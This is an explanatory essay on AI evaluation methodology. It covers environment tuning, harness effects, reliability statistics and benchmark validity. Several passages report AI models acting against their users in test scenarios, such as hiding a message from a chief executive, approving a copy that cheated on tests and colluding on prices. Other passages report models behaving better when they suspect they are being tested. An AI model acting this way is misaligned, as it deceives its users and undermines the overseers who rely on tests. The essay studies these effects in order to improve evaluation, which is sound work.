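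This is circular analysis because the researchers select an environment for having produced bad behaviour, then treat a drop after one change as the effect of that change. In this example, they could catch the mistake by running the environment again with the threat still in place. But when researchers tune an environment, they can also find wording that really does produce bad behaviour, but only alongside the threat's exact text. Almost any edit might then lower the rate of bad behaviour, including edits that leave the threat in place.

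Järviniemi and colleagues modified their first environments because these typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour. They tested each change on random combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models to avoid tuning the environment to one combination or one model.

This protection was incomplete. They included a stated goal in 89% of runs and a goal conflict in 75%, so they learned more about which modifications worked under those conditions. That could exaggerate the effects of both factors. They don't consider this a major limitation. Their other results give some support for that view, because efficacy and oversight had little effect even though the runs were also skewed towards cases where the unsanctioned action would work (85%) and nobody would check it (75%).

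The researchers say their precautions address construct validity but not ecological validity. The precautions make it more likely that a measured effect comes from the factor being tested, at least in these environments. They can't make the environments resemble ordinary office work, because the researchers tuned those environments to produce misbehaviour. A model might also treat a dramatic scenario as role-play.

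Anthropic warns in a post on its Alignment Science Blog that failure rates may differ between models partly because it did not find the setup most likely to make each model fail. A low rate can therefore mean either that a model is safer or that researchers tuned the test on a different model.

### What the factors explained

Järviniemi and colleagues compared the two groups of factors by measuring how much each improved the regression's predictions, both alone and when added to the other group, and averaging the two results. For example, suppose the strategic factors improve the fit by 60 units alone, the other factors by 50 alone, and all 12 together by 100. Adding the strategic factors to the others then improves the fit by 50 units. The average of 60 and 50 is 55, so the strategic factors' share of the 100 units is 55%.

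In the actual data, the strategic share was slightly over half, and most models fell between 30% and 70%. The researchers find it hard to say whether this is a lot. The share covers only the behaviour that the 12 factors explain, and they leave much unexplained. In a check on a few model-environment pairs, even a regression with extra factors specific to each environment captured only about half of what the settings could have predicted. The strategic share didn't clearly rise or fall with capability.

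Goal instructions and goal conflicts were the most consistent of the strategic factors. They increased unsanctioned behaviour, as expected, in 92% of the cases where they had a clear effect on a model in an environment. Such agreement would be surprising if each effect came from a quirk of one scenario.

The small effect of efficacy is only weak evidence that the models weren't choosing actions for their consequences, because the clues about efficacy were often subtle. In one case, the user's calendar showed a meeting later that day with the recipient of an email, so withholding the email would not keep the information from that person. A model that missed the calendar entry would act the same way as one that saw it and disregarded it. Goal conflicts were much harder to miss, since the messages often discussed them for several paragraphs.

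Adding more irrelevant material to the environment increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models and decreased it in Meta's. It had almost no effect on Google's models and mixed effects on OpenAI's. A test with less of this material could therefore make Anthropic's models look better and Meta's look worse.

### When one environment produces the result

More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict, with the largest effects in Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. But much of this sensitivity came from GPU Procurement, where the three models almost always sent the email unless there was a goal conflict, in which case they often asked the user for clarification instead. The test counted this as unsanctioned because the order was urgent and the user was busy, although a careful human assistant might have done the same.

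Järviniemi and colleagues repeated the analysis after excluding four environments, including GPU Procurement, in which the unsanctioned behaviour could be innocent. The effects of goal instructions and goal conflict became much smaller for the more capable half of the models. If the researchers had used only GPU Procurement, they might have concluded that the newest Claude models act against their users when goals conflict. If they had used only the other environments, they might have missed a real change in behaviour, even if it was mostly a tendency to ask questions.

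How often a model behaves in unsanctioned ways can depend heavily on the environment. Opus 4.5 produced 344 of its 532 cases of unsanctioned behaviour in GPU Procurement, the other 188 in one email scenario, and none in the remaining nine environments.

The ranking of models can also change completely:

| Model | Didn't send the email about chips | Hid a message from the chief executive | Approved a model that had cheated on tests | Didn't flag a wrong automated decision |
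|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 6% | 1% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 25% | 63% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 2% | 100% | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 0% | 3% | 83% |

A different one of the four models does worst in each environment. These four are extreme cases among the 23 models, but every figure comes from at least 300 runs, so the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

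Not all of these results reflect propensity. In the third environment, the model had to read transcripts of copies of itself and recommend whether to deploy them, and many models didn't read all the transcripts. The researchers think confusion also explains some failures in the fourth. Averaging these columns into one "misbehaviour score" would combine caution, carelessness and possibly self-interest.

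### Evaluation awareness

Some features of an environment may change what a model does because they suggest that it is being tested. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well in a test might behave well generally, or it might be responding to signs of the test.

Järviniemi and colleagues used GPT-5 to search the transcripts of models whose reasoning they could read for signs of suspicion. The clear cases all came from Claude models. Opus 4.5 voiced at least some suspicion in 30% of the runs they checked, though it was usually unsure. The rate was 2% in the environment with the message about discontinuing the AI, 6% in GPU Procurement and 69% in an email scenario adapted from a published test.

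Such differences could distort a comparison between environments. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it believes a situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 2% of the time in one environment and 69% of the time in another, it will misbehave in 9.8% of runs in the first and 3.1% in the second. The model would seem to behave better in the second environment only because that environment was less convincing. The researchers didn't have enough evidence to tell whether suspicion changed behaviour in their data.

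Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes an experiment that added a note to every prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. With the note, almost all the models mentioned being in a test more often and showed much less bias in a task about betting and donations. This is weaker evidence about what happens when a model infers for itself that it is being tested, because the note also implies that the model should behave well.

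*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment that tests more directly whether suspicion restrains a model's misbehaviour. Anthropic suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content in Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in the propensity study. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, which would fit with suspicion having restrained it. But suppressing these patterns might also have changed its behaviour in other ways.

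The evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found little change in behaviour when reasoning models said they were in a test. The results may conflict because models can interpret the purpose of a test in different ways. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) separated cases in which Qwen3-32B thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions from cases in which it thought the user was testing its boundaries. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first group. When they inserted one of these thoughts at the start of the model's reasoning, 10 of 11 versions shifted compliance in the expected direction.

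A study that combined both kinds of suspicion could find almost no average effect even if each had a large one. This result comes from one model and one dataset, but it means awareness doesn't always make a model look safer. A model that thinks a harmful request is a test of its skill may be more willing to comply.

Evaluators can't rely on a model's answers to show whether it suspects a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models using 16 pairs of prompts, in which the model was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguished the two. Given one benchmark question and one ordinary conversation, this direction identified the benchmark question more than 70% of the time in each model's best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers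 to questions from an honesty test showed no sign of awareness that it was being tested. Strengthening the internal signal made the models they tried this on more likely to mention a test.

However, benchmark questions differ from ordinary conversations in style and subject, so the models may partly have been detecting those differences without inferring that they were being tested. The internal signal also correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with whether an answer mentioned a test.

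*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise reports very few visible signs of awareness, but it treats such checks as likely to miss cases, so a low count from transcripts is only a lower bound.

Making an environment look more realistic may not keep a model from suspecting a test. According to *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, awareness depends more on whether the task is plausible than on how realistic the scenario is. This fits the propensity study, where extra filler had only a modest effect on suspicion in two of the three Claude 4.5 models. A detailed office with believable emails may still look like a test if the model's task makes no sense.

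Heidari and colleagues mention one outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model too often talked about being in a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". Using more environments helps only if some are more convincing than others. A model that recognised all 11 environments as tests could behave well in every one and still behave differently in real use.

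### The harness as part of the environment

Changing the harness can change a model's score even when the tasks stay the same. In the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, a model has to explore unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, work out each game's rules and goal, and solve it in as few actions as possible. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

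ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how two harnesses differ. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that Astra can reuse earlier work.

The two headline scores also used different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before acting. The full results show that this explains little of the gap:

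| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, changing the harness adds 36 points. Going from low to maximum effort adds 45 points with the Standard harness but less than one with the other, partly because scores near 100% have little room to rise. An evaluator who tested effort with only one harness would misjudge how much it matters. The regression in the propensity study could miss this sort of interaction because it assumes that each factor has the same effect whatever the others are. Järviniemi and colleagues tested for a few interactions and found none significant.

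OpenAI had found a similar problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

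OpenAI's explanation is plausible, although the company benefits from higher scores and recommends the settings it uses in its own products. A person who forgot their plan after every move would also struggle with these games. OpenAI gives a score only for the two settings together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Testing each one separately, as in a factorial design, would show this.

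ARC Prize treats the Standard score of 62.7% as the comparable figure, because every company's model gets the same minimal harness. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

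The higher score may be more useful to someone who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's own tools, but they can't use it to tell whether Astra is better than a rival tested with the Standard harness. Long business simulations call for the same caution. Vending-Bench and YC-Bench both cut off older history, so they may underrate a model that would remember more in the product people use.

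## How many environments does a conclusion need, and at what cost?

Suppose an evaluator can run each model only 12 times. They could do all 12 runs in one simulated shop, or one run in each of 12 different environments. The first plan gives a precise average for that shop, while the second gives a rougher result that depends less on the quirks of any one environment. The better choice depends on how much models' relative strengths change between environments, and researchers who study exams have long had a way to calculate this.

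### Generalizability theory

Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory in a 1972 book on measuring people. An examiner may want to know how well a pupil writes, but the pupil's mark also depends on the essay topic and the marker. The theory splits the variation in marks into parts, then predicts how much each part would shrink if the examiner added topics or markers.

When all models face the same environments, three parts matter:

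- M is the variance between models in their average score over all the environments of interest.
- I is the variance from interactions between models and environments, such as one model being unusually good at shops and another at programming.
- R is the variance from chance between runs of the same model in the same environment.

The difficulty of an environment drops out, because it lowers every model's score equally. With e environments and r runs of each model in each one, averaging divides I by e and R by e × r:

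reliability = M / (M + I/e + R/(e × r)).

Reliability runs from 0 to 1. If two evaluators each drew their own environments from the same pool and tested the same models, their scores would correlate at about this value. With M = 1 and R = 3, the 12 runs give:

| Environments | Runs in each | Reliability if I = 2 | Reliability if I = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
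| 12 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

With I = 2, even unlimited runs in one shop would raise the reliability to only 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33. With I = 0, extra environments don't help, and only more runs would. So people who disagree about whether separate environments are needed are in effect disagreeing about how large I is compared with M, which researchers can measure.

### How large is the interaction?

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated these variances from 29,923 attempts at tasks from nine agent benchmarks. The data cover 13 harnesses and 54 models, counting a model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. Most combinations of task, model and harness occur only once, so tasks take the place of runs in the formula.

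If M is set to 1, they estimate I at about 0.9 when every model uses the same harness, and R at about 6.7. A benchmark with 300 tasks divides R by 300, so its high value matters less than it seems. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a ranking from 0.44 to 0.75.

The number of harnesses limits any further improvement in reliability. Some models gain more than others from a particular harness, which adds a variance of about 0.2 that shrinks only if the evaluator adds harnesses. With a single harness, even an unlimited number of benchmarks couldn't raise the reliability above 1/1.2, or roughly 0.8. Unlimited tasks on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153.

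Someone who wants to rank complete agents, each with its own harness, is in a much better position. The harness is then part of what they are measuring, and reliability within the nine benchmarks is between 0.94 and 0.99.

The estimate of I is uncertain. One of its two components could be almost zero or slightly larger than M, and 11 of the 13 harnesses appear on only one benchmark, so their effects are hard to separate from those of the benchmarks. Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks would imply a lower value, about 0.4, if chance played no part. A lower value is expected because Epoch AI's models span many years, which makes M larger.

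Reliability therefore also depends on which models are in the comparison. If a buyer considers only this year's best models, M might fall to a quarter of its value while I and R stay the same. The reliability of 12 environments with one run each would then fall from 0.71 to 0.38. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found something similar in tests where one language model marks another's answers. When he compared only ten leading models, differences between them accounted for 1.9–4.2% of the variance in marks on three of four question sets.

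These estimates are about capability, or at least the quality of answers. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, made a similar calculation for four safety benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the refusal of harmless requests. The combined safety score had a reliability of 0.25, which Gringras projects would rise to only 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and eight harnesses. If the interaction between models and benchmarks were the only source of error, these figures would make I about 12 times as large as M, and an evaluator would need 48 benchmarks to reach a reliability of 0.8.

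The main estimate comes from five models and has a 95% interval of 0 to 0.88, so it doesn't show that propensities vary 12 times as much as capabilities do. At the top of that range, I would be only about half of M. The four benchmarks also measure different things, so a model that is unbiased but sycophantic in every setting would contribute to the interaction even though its behaviour never changed. This is a good reason not to combine the four scores, but it doesn't show that sycophancy varies between settings. Measuring that would require several environments that all test for sycophancy.

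Gringras has direct evidence that the harness can matter for a single propensity. One harness splits a question into parts and gives them to separate copies of the model. On the same sycophancy questions, it made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 percentage points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. Because of the splitting, the copies often didn't see the multiple-choice options, so the harness may have changed the test more than it changed the models' character.

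For long business simulations, good estimates of I seem to be missing altogether, because few models have run in more than one of them.

### Hierarchical models

An evaluator with only three runs in each environment has a choice of two bad averages. Treating each environment separately gives noisy results, and combining all the runs hides real differences. A hierarchical model is a compromise. It estimates a model's result in one environment partly from its runs there and partly from its results elsewhere:

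estimate = w × (average here) + (1 − w) × (average elsewhere), with w = V / (V + R/n).

V is the variance in the model's true results between environments, R is again the variance between runs, and n is the number of runs in this environment. Suppose a model averages $12,000 over three runs in one shop and $8,000 in similar shops. If the standard deviation is $2,000 both between shops and between runs, w is 0.75 and the estimate is $11,000. After a single run of $12,000, the estimate would be $10,000, because one good run is weaker evidence than three that this shop suits the model. Statisticians call this method partial pooling.

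*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides software for such models, which the UK AI Security Institute also used in its study of 12 environmental factors. The software is meant to work with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. It uses Bayesian statistics, in which researchers state beforehand which values they consider plausible and then update those beliefs with the data. The result is a range of plausible values instead of a single figure.

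In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. A simple average over all the questions is 78%, which is close to the reasoning score mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance is roughly midway between the two scores.

But two areas are too few to estimate how much performance varies across areas in general, so the results depend heavily on the researchers' starting assumptions. They assumed a spread between areas on the order of 0.1 in log-odds, while these two differ by about 1.8. A hierarchical model makes better use of a few environments, but it can't substitute for testing more of them.

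### Which environments do the results apply to?

The reliability formula assumes that the evaluator drew the environments at random from the settings they care about, but hardly anyone does this. Researchers build simulations because they have an idea for one or the setting is easy to simulate, which is presumably why so many simulations are of shops. An evaluator who estimated I from five simulated shops would learn how much models' strengths vary between shops, but the estimate would probably be too low for a claim about office work in general.

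Researchers can also choose environments for the results they produce. Järviniemi and colleagues modified theirs until models misbehaved, so these environments are a poor sample of ordinary offices, even if the statistical analysis is sound.

The sample can also be smaller than it looks. If 12 environments are four scenarios in three versions each, and the versions of each scenario favour the same models, the evaluator should divide I by 4, not 12. In the worked example, this lowers the reliability from 0.71 to 0.57.

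Hardy and colleagues define their population as agent benchmarks like the current ones, and add that this doesn't establish that a benchmark represents all real-world uses. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three ways of prompting a model as a sample of the strategies people commonly use. That may be reasonable, but the statistics can't confirm it because they describe only those three.

Anand's study shows how much reliability can depend on the choice of judges. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, he calculated the highest reliability that one judge could reach with unlimited questions. It was 0.60 when the judges came from a panel of nine that included an old model and a deliberately weak one, and 0.80 when they came from six current models. The questions were the same, so a report of either figure needs to describe the judges.

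Even ordinary questions involve a similar choice. *New Report*, an announcement from NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second, because estimates of the second carry added uncertainty from which questions happened to be included in the benchmark.

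### What can five runs show?

Vending-Bench 2 averages five runs per model. Suppose the balances of each model vary between runs with a standard deviation s of $2,000. With n runs per model, the smallest gap between two averages that counts as significant at the 5% level is

gap = t × s × √(2/n).

For two groups of five runs, t is 2.31, so the smallest statistically significant gap is 2.31 × $2,000 × √0.4, or about $2,900. A smaller gap could easily be chance. If the true difference were exactly $2,900, the test would miss it about half of the time. An evaluator would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of around $4,000.

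GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol is $1,087. With the same standard deviation, Andon Labs would need about 28 runs of each model for a gap of that size to be significant. At $810 per run for Astra and $104 for Sol, the runs would cost about $25,600 in total, and the result would apply only to this one vending machine environment.

The assumed $2,000 may be too low or too high for a given model, and balances don't follow a bell curve if a few runs end in bankruptcy. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) handles a similar problem by separating whether a run makes a genuine attempt at the task from how much scores vary among the runs that do. An evaluator of simulated shops could likewise report how often a model goes bankrupt and how much it earns when it doesn't.

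Agents' results often differ widely between runs. In *ResearchGym* (2026), which gives agents real AI research problems, scores on one task averaged 30.75 with a spread of ±37.39, and the best of three runs scored 80.4. The voice assistants in *EVA-Bench* (2026) varied more between repeats of the same scenario than between different scenarios on all nine measures.

Many papers nevertheless give readers no way to judge the effect of chance. Of the 628 that Anand checked, fewer than one in four stated whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once. He also calculated that the smallest difference a test marked by a language model could detect was between 0.41 and 1.24 points on a five-point scale, depending on the questions. The median of 60 published improvements was 0.28 points, which is below that range.

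### The cost of a run and of an environment

Running the nine benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues analysed cost more than $47,000 in full, or about $1.60 per attempt if that figure covers every attempt in their data. One simulated year with Astra costs as much as 500 such attempts. The comparison is crude because the models and their prices differ, but it shows why a leaderboard of simulated shops has only five runs per model while a benchmark has hundreds of tasks.

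Epoch AI describes a run of Vending-Bench 2 as spanning many millions of tokens. Long runs are expensive partly because agents repeatedly reread earlier text. In *ResearchGym*, the agents read about 100 tokens for every one they wrote (40 million compared with 0.4 million), because the harness sends much of the history back to the model at each step.

Some benchmarks, however, are expensive. Luettgau and colleagues note that a single task in some agent benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a coding benchmark in which models work alone for weeks.

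New environments also have to be built. If building one costs B and running every model in it once costs C, the number of runs per environment that gives the most reliability for the money is

r = √((R × B) / (I × C)).

Suppose a hand-built environment costs $10,000 and running all the models once costs $1,000. With R = 3 and I = 2 as before, r is about 4. If environments cost almost nothing, the evaluator should run each model once in as many environments as possible.

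That may soon be realistic for simple environments. The automated method in *AutoEnv* (2025) generates them for about $4.12 each, so its 36 test environments would cost around $150. But cheap environments can differ in ways their designers didn't intend. Models scored slightly higher in environments designed to reverse the usual meaning of what the model saw, probably because those environments had turned out simpler. When the researchers reversed the meanings in ordinary environments and kept the rules the same, scores fell.

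### Broad benchmarks compared with targeted simulations

Results from a broad suite are easier to compare over time. Epoch AI started tracking nine more benchmarks in June 2026 and another 13 by early July, and seven of the latest ones feed into its capability index. Models tested on both old and new benchmarks make it possible to put all the scores on the same scale. When a simulation is replaced by a new version, old and new scores can't be compared unless somebody runs the old models again. For instance, a result of $5,000 doesn't mean the same thing in the two versions of Vending-Bench.

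A suite needs constant renewal because benchmarks become too easy. With OpenAI's preferred harness, Astra already scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher. On Vending-Bench 2, a better model could still finish with a much higher balance than Astra's. A test can also be too hard. Harbor-Index combines 82 difficult tasks from 29 benchmarks. In Hardy and colleagues' data, no system solved any of the tasks taken from five of those benchmarks, so those tasks can't yet distinguish one model from another.

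Leakage into training data affects fixed questions and simulations differently. A model can memorise the answers to leaked questions. If it does so for a tenth of a benchmark, a model that would have scored 60% gets 64%, and evaluators can't detect the increase from the score alone. A simulation has no list of answers to memorise, but a model can learn its rules, as Claude Fable 5.2 did with Vending-Bench. Evaluators can change a simulation's prices and suppliers between runs fairly easily, whereas they have to write new questions to replace leaked ones.

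Simulations usually give more detail about why a model failed. *WorkWorlds* (2026) compares agents in a full simulated company with agents in small environments built around each task. Agents in the full company needed an average of 12.1 tool calls to reach the relevant evidence, compared with 7.8 in the small environments, and found it less often. An evaluator can see from this that searching was part of the problem, which a pass rate alone wouldn't show.

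Benchmarks can also provide some detail if evaluators ask each question more than once. NIST describes a set of logic questions and a set of table questions, and models averaged about 83% on both. Performance varied more from question to question on the table set, while models gave less consistent answers to repeated questions on the logic set.

The comparison in *WorkWorlds* also shows that how somebody builds a simulated environment can affect an agent's score, and possibly the ranking of agents, even when the tasks are the same. Pass rates were higher in the small environments on seven of the eight tasks, and the best agent changed on three of them. Some of those changes may be chance, since each comparison rests on 20 to 56 checks per agent in each setting. A faulty rule in a simulator, such as the afternoon deliveries in the first Vending-Bench, affects every run, whereas a faulty question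 in a benchmark affects one result in hundreds.

The best argument for a broad suite is that it covers many settings for little money. Hardy and colleagues estimate that running about 14 tasks from each of the nine benchmarks would be enough for a reliability of 0.71 and would cost $8,144, which is 83% less than running everything. One simulated shop seems unlikely to be as useful to somebody who doesn't know what people will use a model for.

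A shop owner does know, and this is where a targeted simulation has its best case. The owner wants to find the model that does best in their shop, so a model's special talent for shops is part of what they want to measure. I then counts in the simulation's favour:

reliability for this shop = (M + I) / (M + I + R/r).

With M = 1, I = 2, R = 3 and 12 runs, the ratio is 3/3.25, or 0.92. The same 12 runs gave 0.31 for ranking models in general. If the owner instead spread the runs over 12 other environments, the average score would account for only about 24% of the variance in how well models do in the shop.

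However, the figure of 0.92 applies only to the simulated shop. How well the runs predict results in the real one depends on how strongly a model's special strengths in the simulation correlate with its special strengths in reality. If the correlation is 0.5, the simulation accounts for 41% of the variance in real results, which is still more than the broad average does. If it is zero, the simulation accounts for 10%. The broad average becomes the better predictor when the correlation falls below about 0.26, and nobody has yet measured that correlation for a simulated shop.

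## How should an evaluator match an environment to a question?

The shop owner knows exactly what they want to predict, but many evaluators start with a word such as "reasoning" or "reliability" and have to find a test for it. To see how well researchers do this, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models or substantially changed an existing one.

The review began with 46,114 papers published no later than 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened those for relevance, leaving 522, which 29 experts then read, keeping 445.

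Most of the papers (78%) defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took all their questions from readily available datasets. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

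These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it is a poor guide to simulations such as Vending-Bench 2.

Bean and colleagues turned the weaknesses into a checklist for people who design benchmarks:

- Define the property, and measure its parts separately if it has several.
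- Measure that property and nothing else.
- Choose tasks that represent the whole range of relevant tasks.
- Explain the limitations of any reused data.
- Prepare for questions to leak into training data.
- Use statistics to compare models.
- Analyse the errors that models make.
- Justify the claim that the benchmark measures the property.

Bean and colleagues try the checklist on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The problems require both reading and reasoning, so the researchers suggest rating how much of each a problem needs, much as ADeLe does. The problems also require arithmetic, but evaluators could take that out of the score by letting the model submit a mathematical expression for the scoring program to calculate. Models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions have leaked into training data. Bean and colleagues conclude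 that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but that it needs a clearer argument to support claims about logical reasoning.

### A procedure that starts with the claim

An evaluator should settle the claim before choosing a test, because the same GSM8K scores are good evidence for one claim and weaker evidence for another. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) does this with a framework by Salaudeen and colleagues. The paper starts with a claim, for example that AI will soon be capable of situational awareness, and then examines whether an evaluation measures the right property, covers all relevant aspects of that property and applies in other settings.

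An evaluator who has to choose or build an environment could work through seven steps:

1. Write down the claim that the result has to support. Nobody can check "this model is reliable", but they can check "this model will pay at least 99% of our invoices on time".
2. Decide whether the claim concerns capability or propensity. A capability test should give the model every reason to try. A propensity test has to leave it a real choice.
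3. List what the real setting demands of the model. A demand that is missing from the list will probably be missing from the test too.
4. Choose an environment that has those demands and few others. Each extra demand gives the model another way to fail that has nothing to do with the claim.
5. Add a control version without the most important demand. As with any ablation, if the model fails just as often in the control, that demand wasn't the cause.
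6. Decide how to score the runs, and what to record about the model's conduct, before running anything. An evaluator who decides afterwards can pick whichever measure gives the most interesting result.
7. State where the result may not apply, such as with a different harness, other instructions or a longer run.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly recommends that, for regulated uses of AI, institutions set their standards of evidence before testing begins, where possible. It also rejects any universal accuracy threshold. The right threshold depends on how serious the errors are and whether anyone can reverse them. A model that misses 2% of its tasks might be acceptable for sending newsletters but not for ordering medicine.

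### Unwanted demands

The fourth step is harder than it looks, because even a simple question can require more than its author intended. This problem is familiar in developmental psychology, where a child may fail a reasoning test because they didn't understand the question or couldn't remember all of it.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same effect in 13 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One of their tasks used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the more demanding version, the researchers asked the model which sentence was more grammatical, and it had to answer 1 or 2. In the less demanding version, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. A model could assign the correct sentence a higher probability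 and still give the wrong number, because answering also required it to interpret the question and match the sentences to their numbers.

In general, models did worse when the demands were higher, and smaller models lost more. This difference between small and large models was statistically significant in three of the four areas that Hu and Frank tested. The exception was a set of trick questions, such as how much a coat costs if a coat and a chair together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more. (The coat costs $1.50, though $3 comes to mind first.)

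An unwanted demand can therefore change a comparison between models as well as lower their scores. If two models know grammar equally well but only one can handle the format, that model will score higher and appear to know more grammar.

Hu and Frank distinguish unwanted demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but it still tests only arithmetic, whereas turning the same sums into stories also tests reading. Whether a demand is unwanted depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Having to find an invoice in a messy inbox would distort a test of arithmetic, but it belongs in a test of whether a model can pay a company's bills.

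The models in that study are old, and none had been trained to follow instructions, so current assistants would presumably have little trouble answering 1 or 2. But format still matters in newer work. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) compared questions where the model picks a labelled option with questions where it completes a text. Each task tended to suit one format, and giving a model up to ten examples often failed to close the gap between formats. The better format for a task was the same for nearly all the models, so a poor choice of format might distort comparisons between tasks more than comparisons between models. For agents, the harness is probably a bigger source of unwanted demands, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest.

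An evaluator can deal with an extra demand by first testing each part of a task separately. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) had models interpret sentences, both alone and while doing arithmetic. The researchers excluded sentence types that a model understood less than 80% of the time without the arithmetic, and arithmetic problems that it often got wrong. If a model then did much worse on the combined task, the likely cause was having to do both at once.

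### When there is no right answer

The second step is to separate capability from propensity, which need different kinds of score. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) use "benchmark" only for tasks where some answers are better than others, such as finding the best set of products to buy within a budget. They introduce "litmus tests" for trade-offs that have no right answer. A litmus score shows how a model balances two goals, and a higher score isn't better.

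In one litmus test, a model assigns workers to tasks for 30 rounds. The company earns most if the most productive workers always get the largest tasks, but then some workers earn much more than others. The instructions list both revenue and equal pay as goals but don't specify how to weigh them. A score of 0 means the model put equality first, and 1 means it put efficiency first.

Another test repeatedly offers the model $100 now or a larger sum later, and finds the yearly interest rate that best explains its choices. A rate of 7% means the model treats $100 now as worth about $107 in a year, so a lower rate means more patience. In the last test, two agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds, and a score above 0 means they kept prices above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues don't treat this test as a benchmark because it isn't clear that colluding well is a good result.

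| Model | Efficiency (1) or equality (0) | Interest rate | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.16 | 11.9% | 0.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.33 | 8.0% | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 7.0% | 0.71 |

A model could also get a middling score in the first test because it is bad at assigning workers. To check for this, Fish and colleagues told each model to pursue only revenue or only equal pay. Sonnet scored 0.95 out of 1 and GPT-4o scored 0.92. Gemini scored 0.71, so its apparent preference for efficiency may partly reflect incompetence. Any propensity test can include a check like this.

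The models date from 2024, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. More patient models also colluded more, as economic theory predicts, but three models would fall in this order by chance one time in six.

### Which of ten models is generally strongest?

This question is about capability. A checkable claim might be that one model does better on average than the other nine across the kinds of work people commonly give to models. That work is too varied for any single simulation to cover, so the evaluator needs a broad suite, such as the nine benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues analysed. All ten models should use the same harness, or preferably the same few harnesses.

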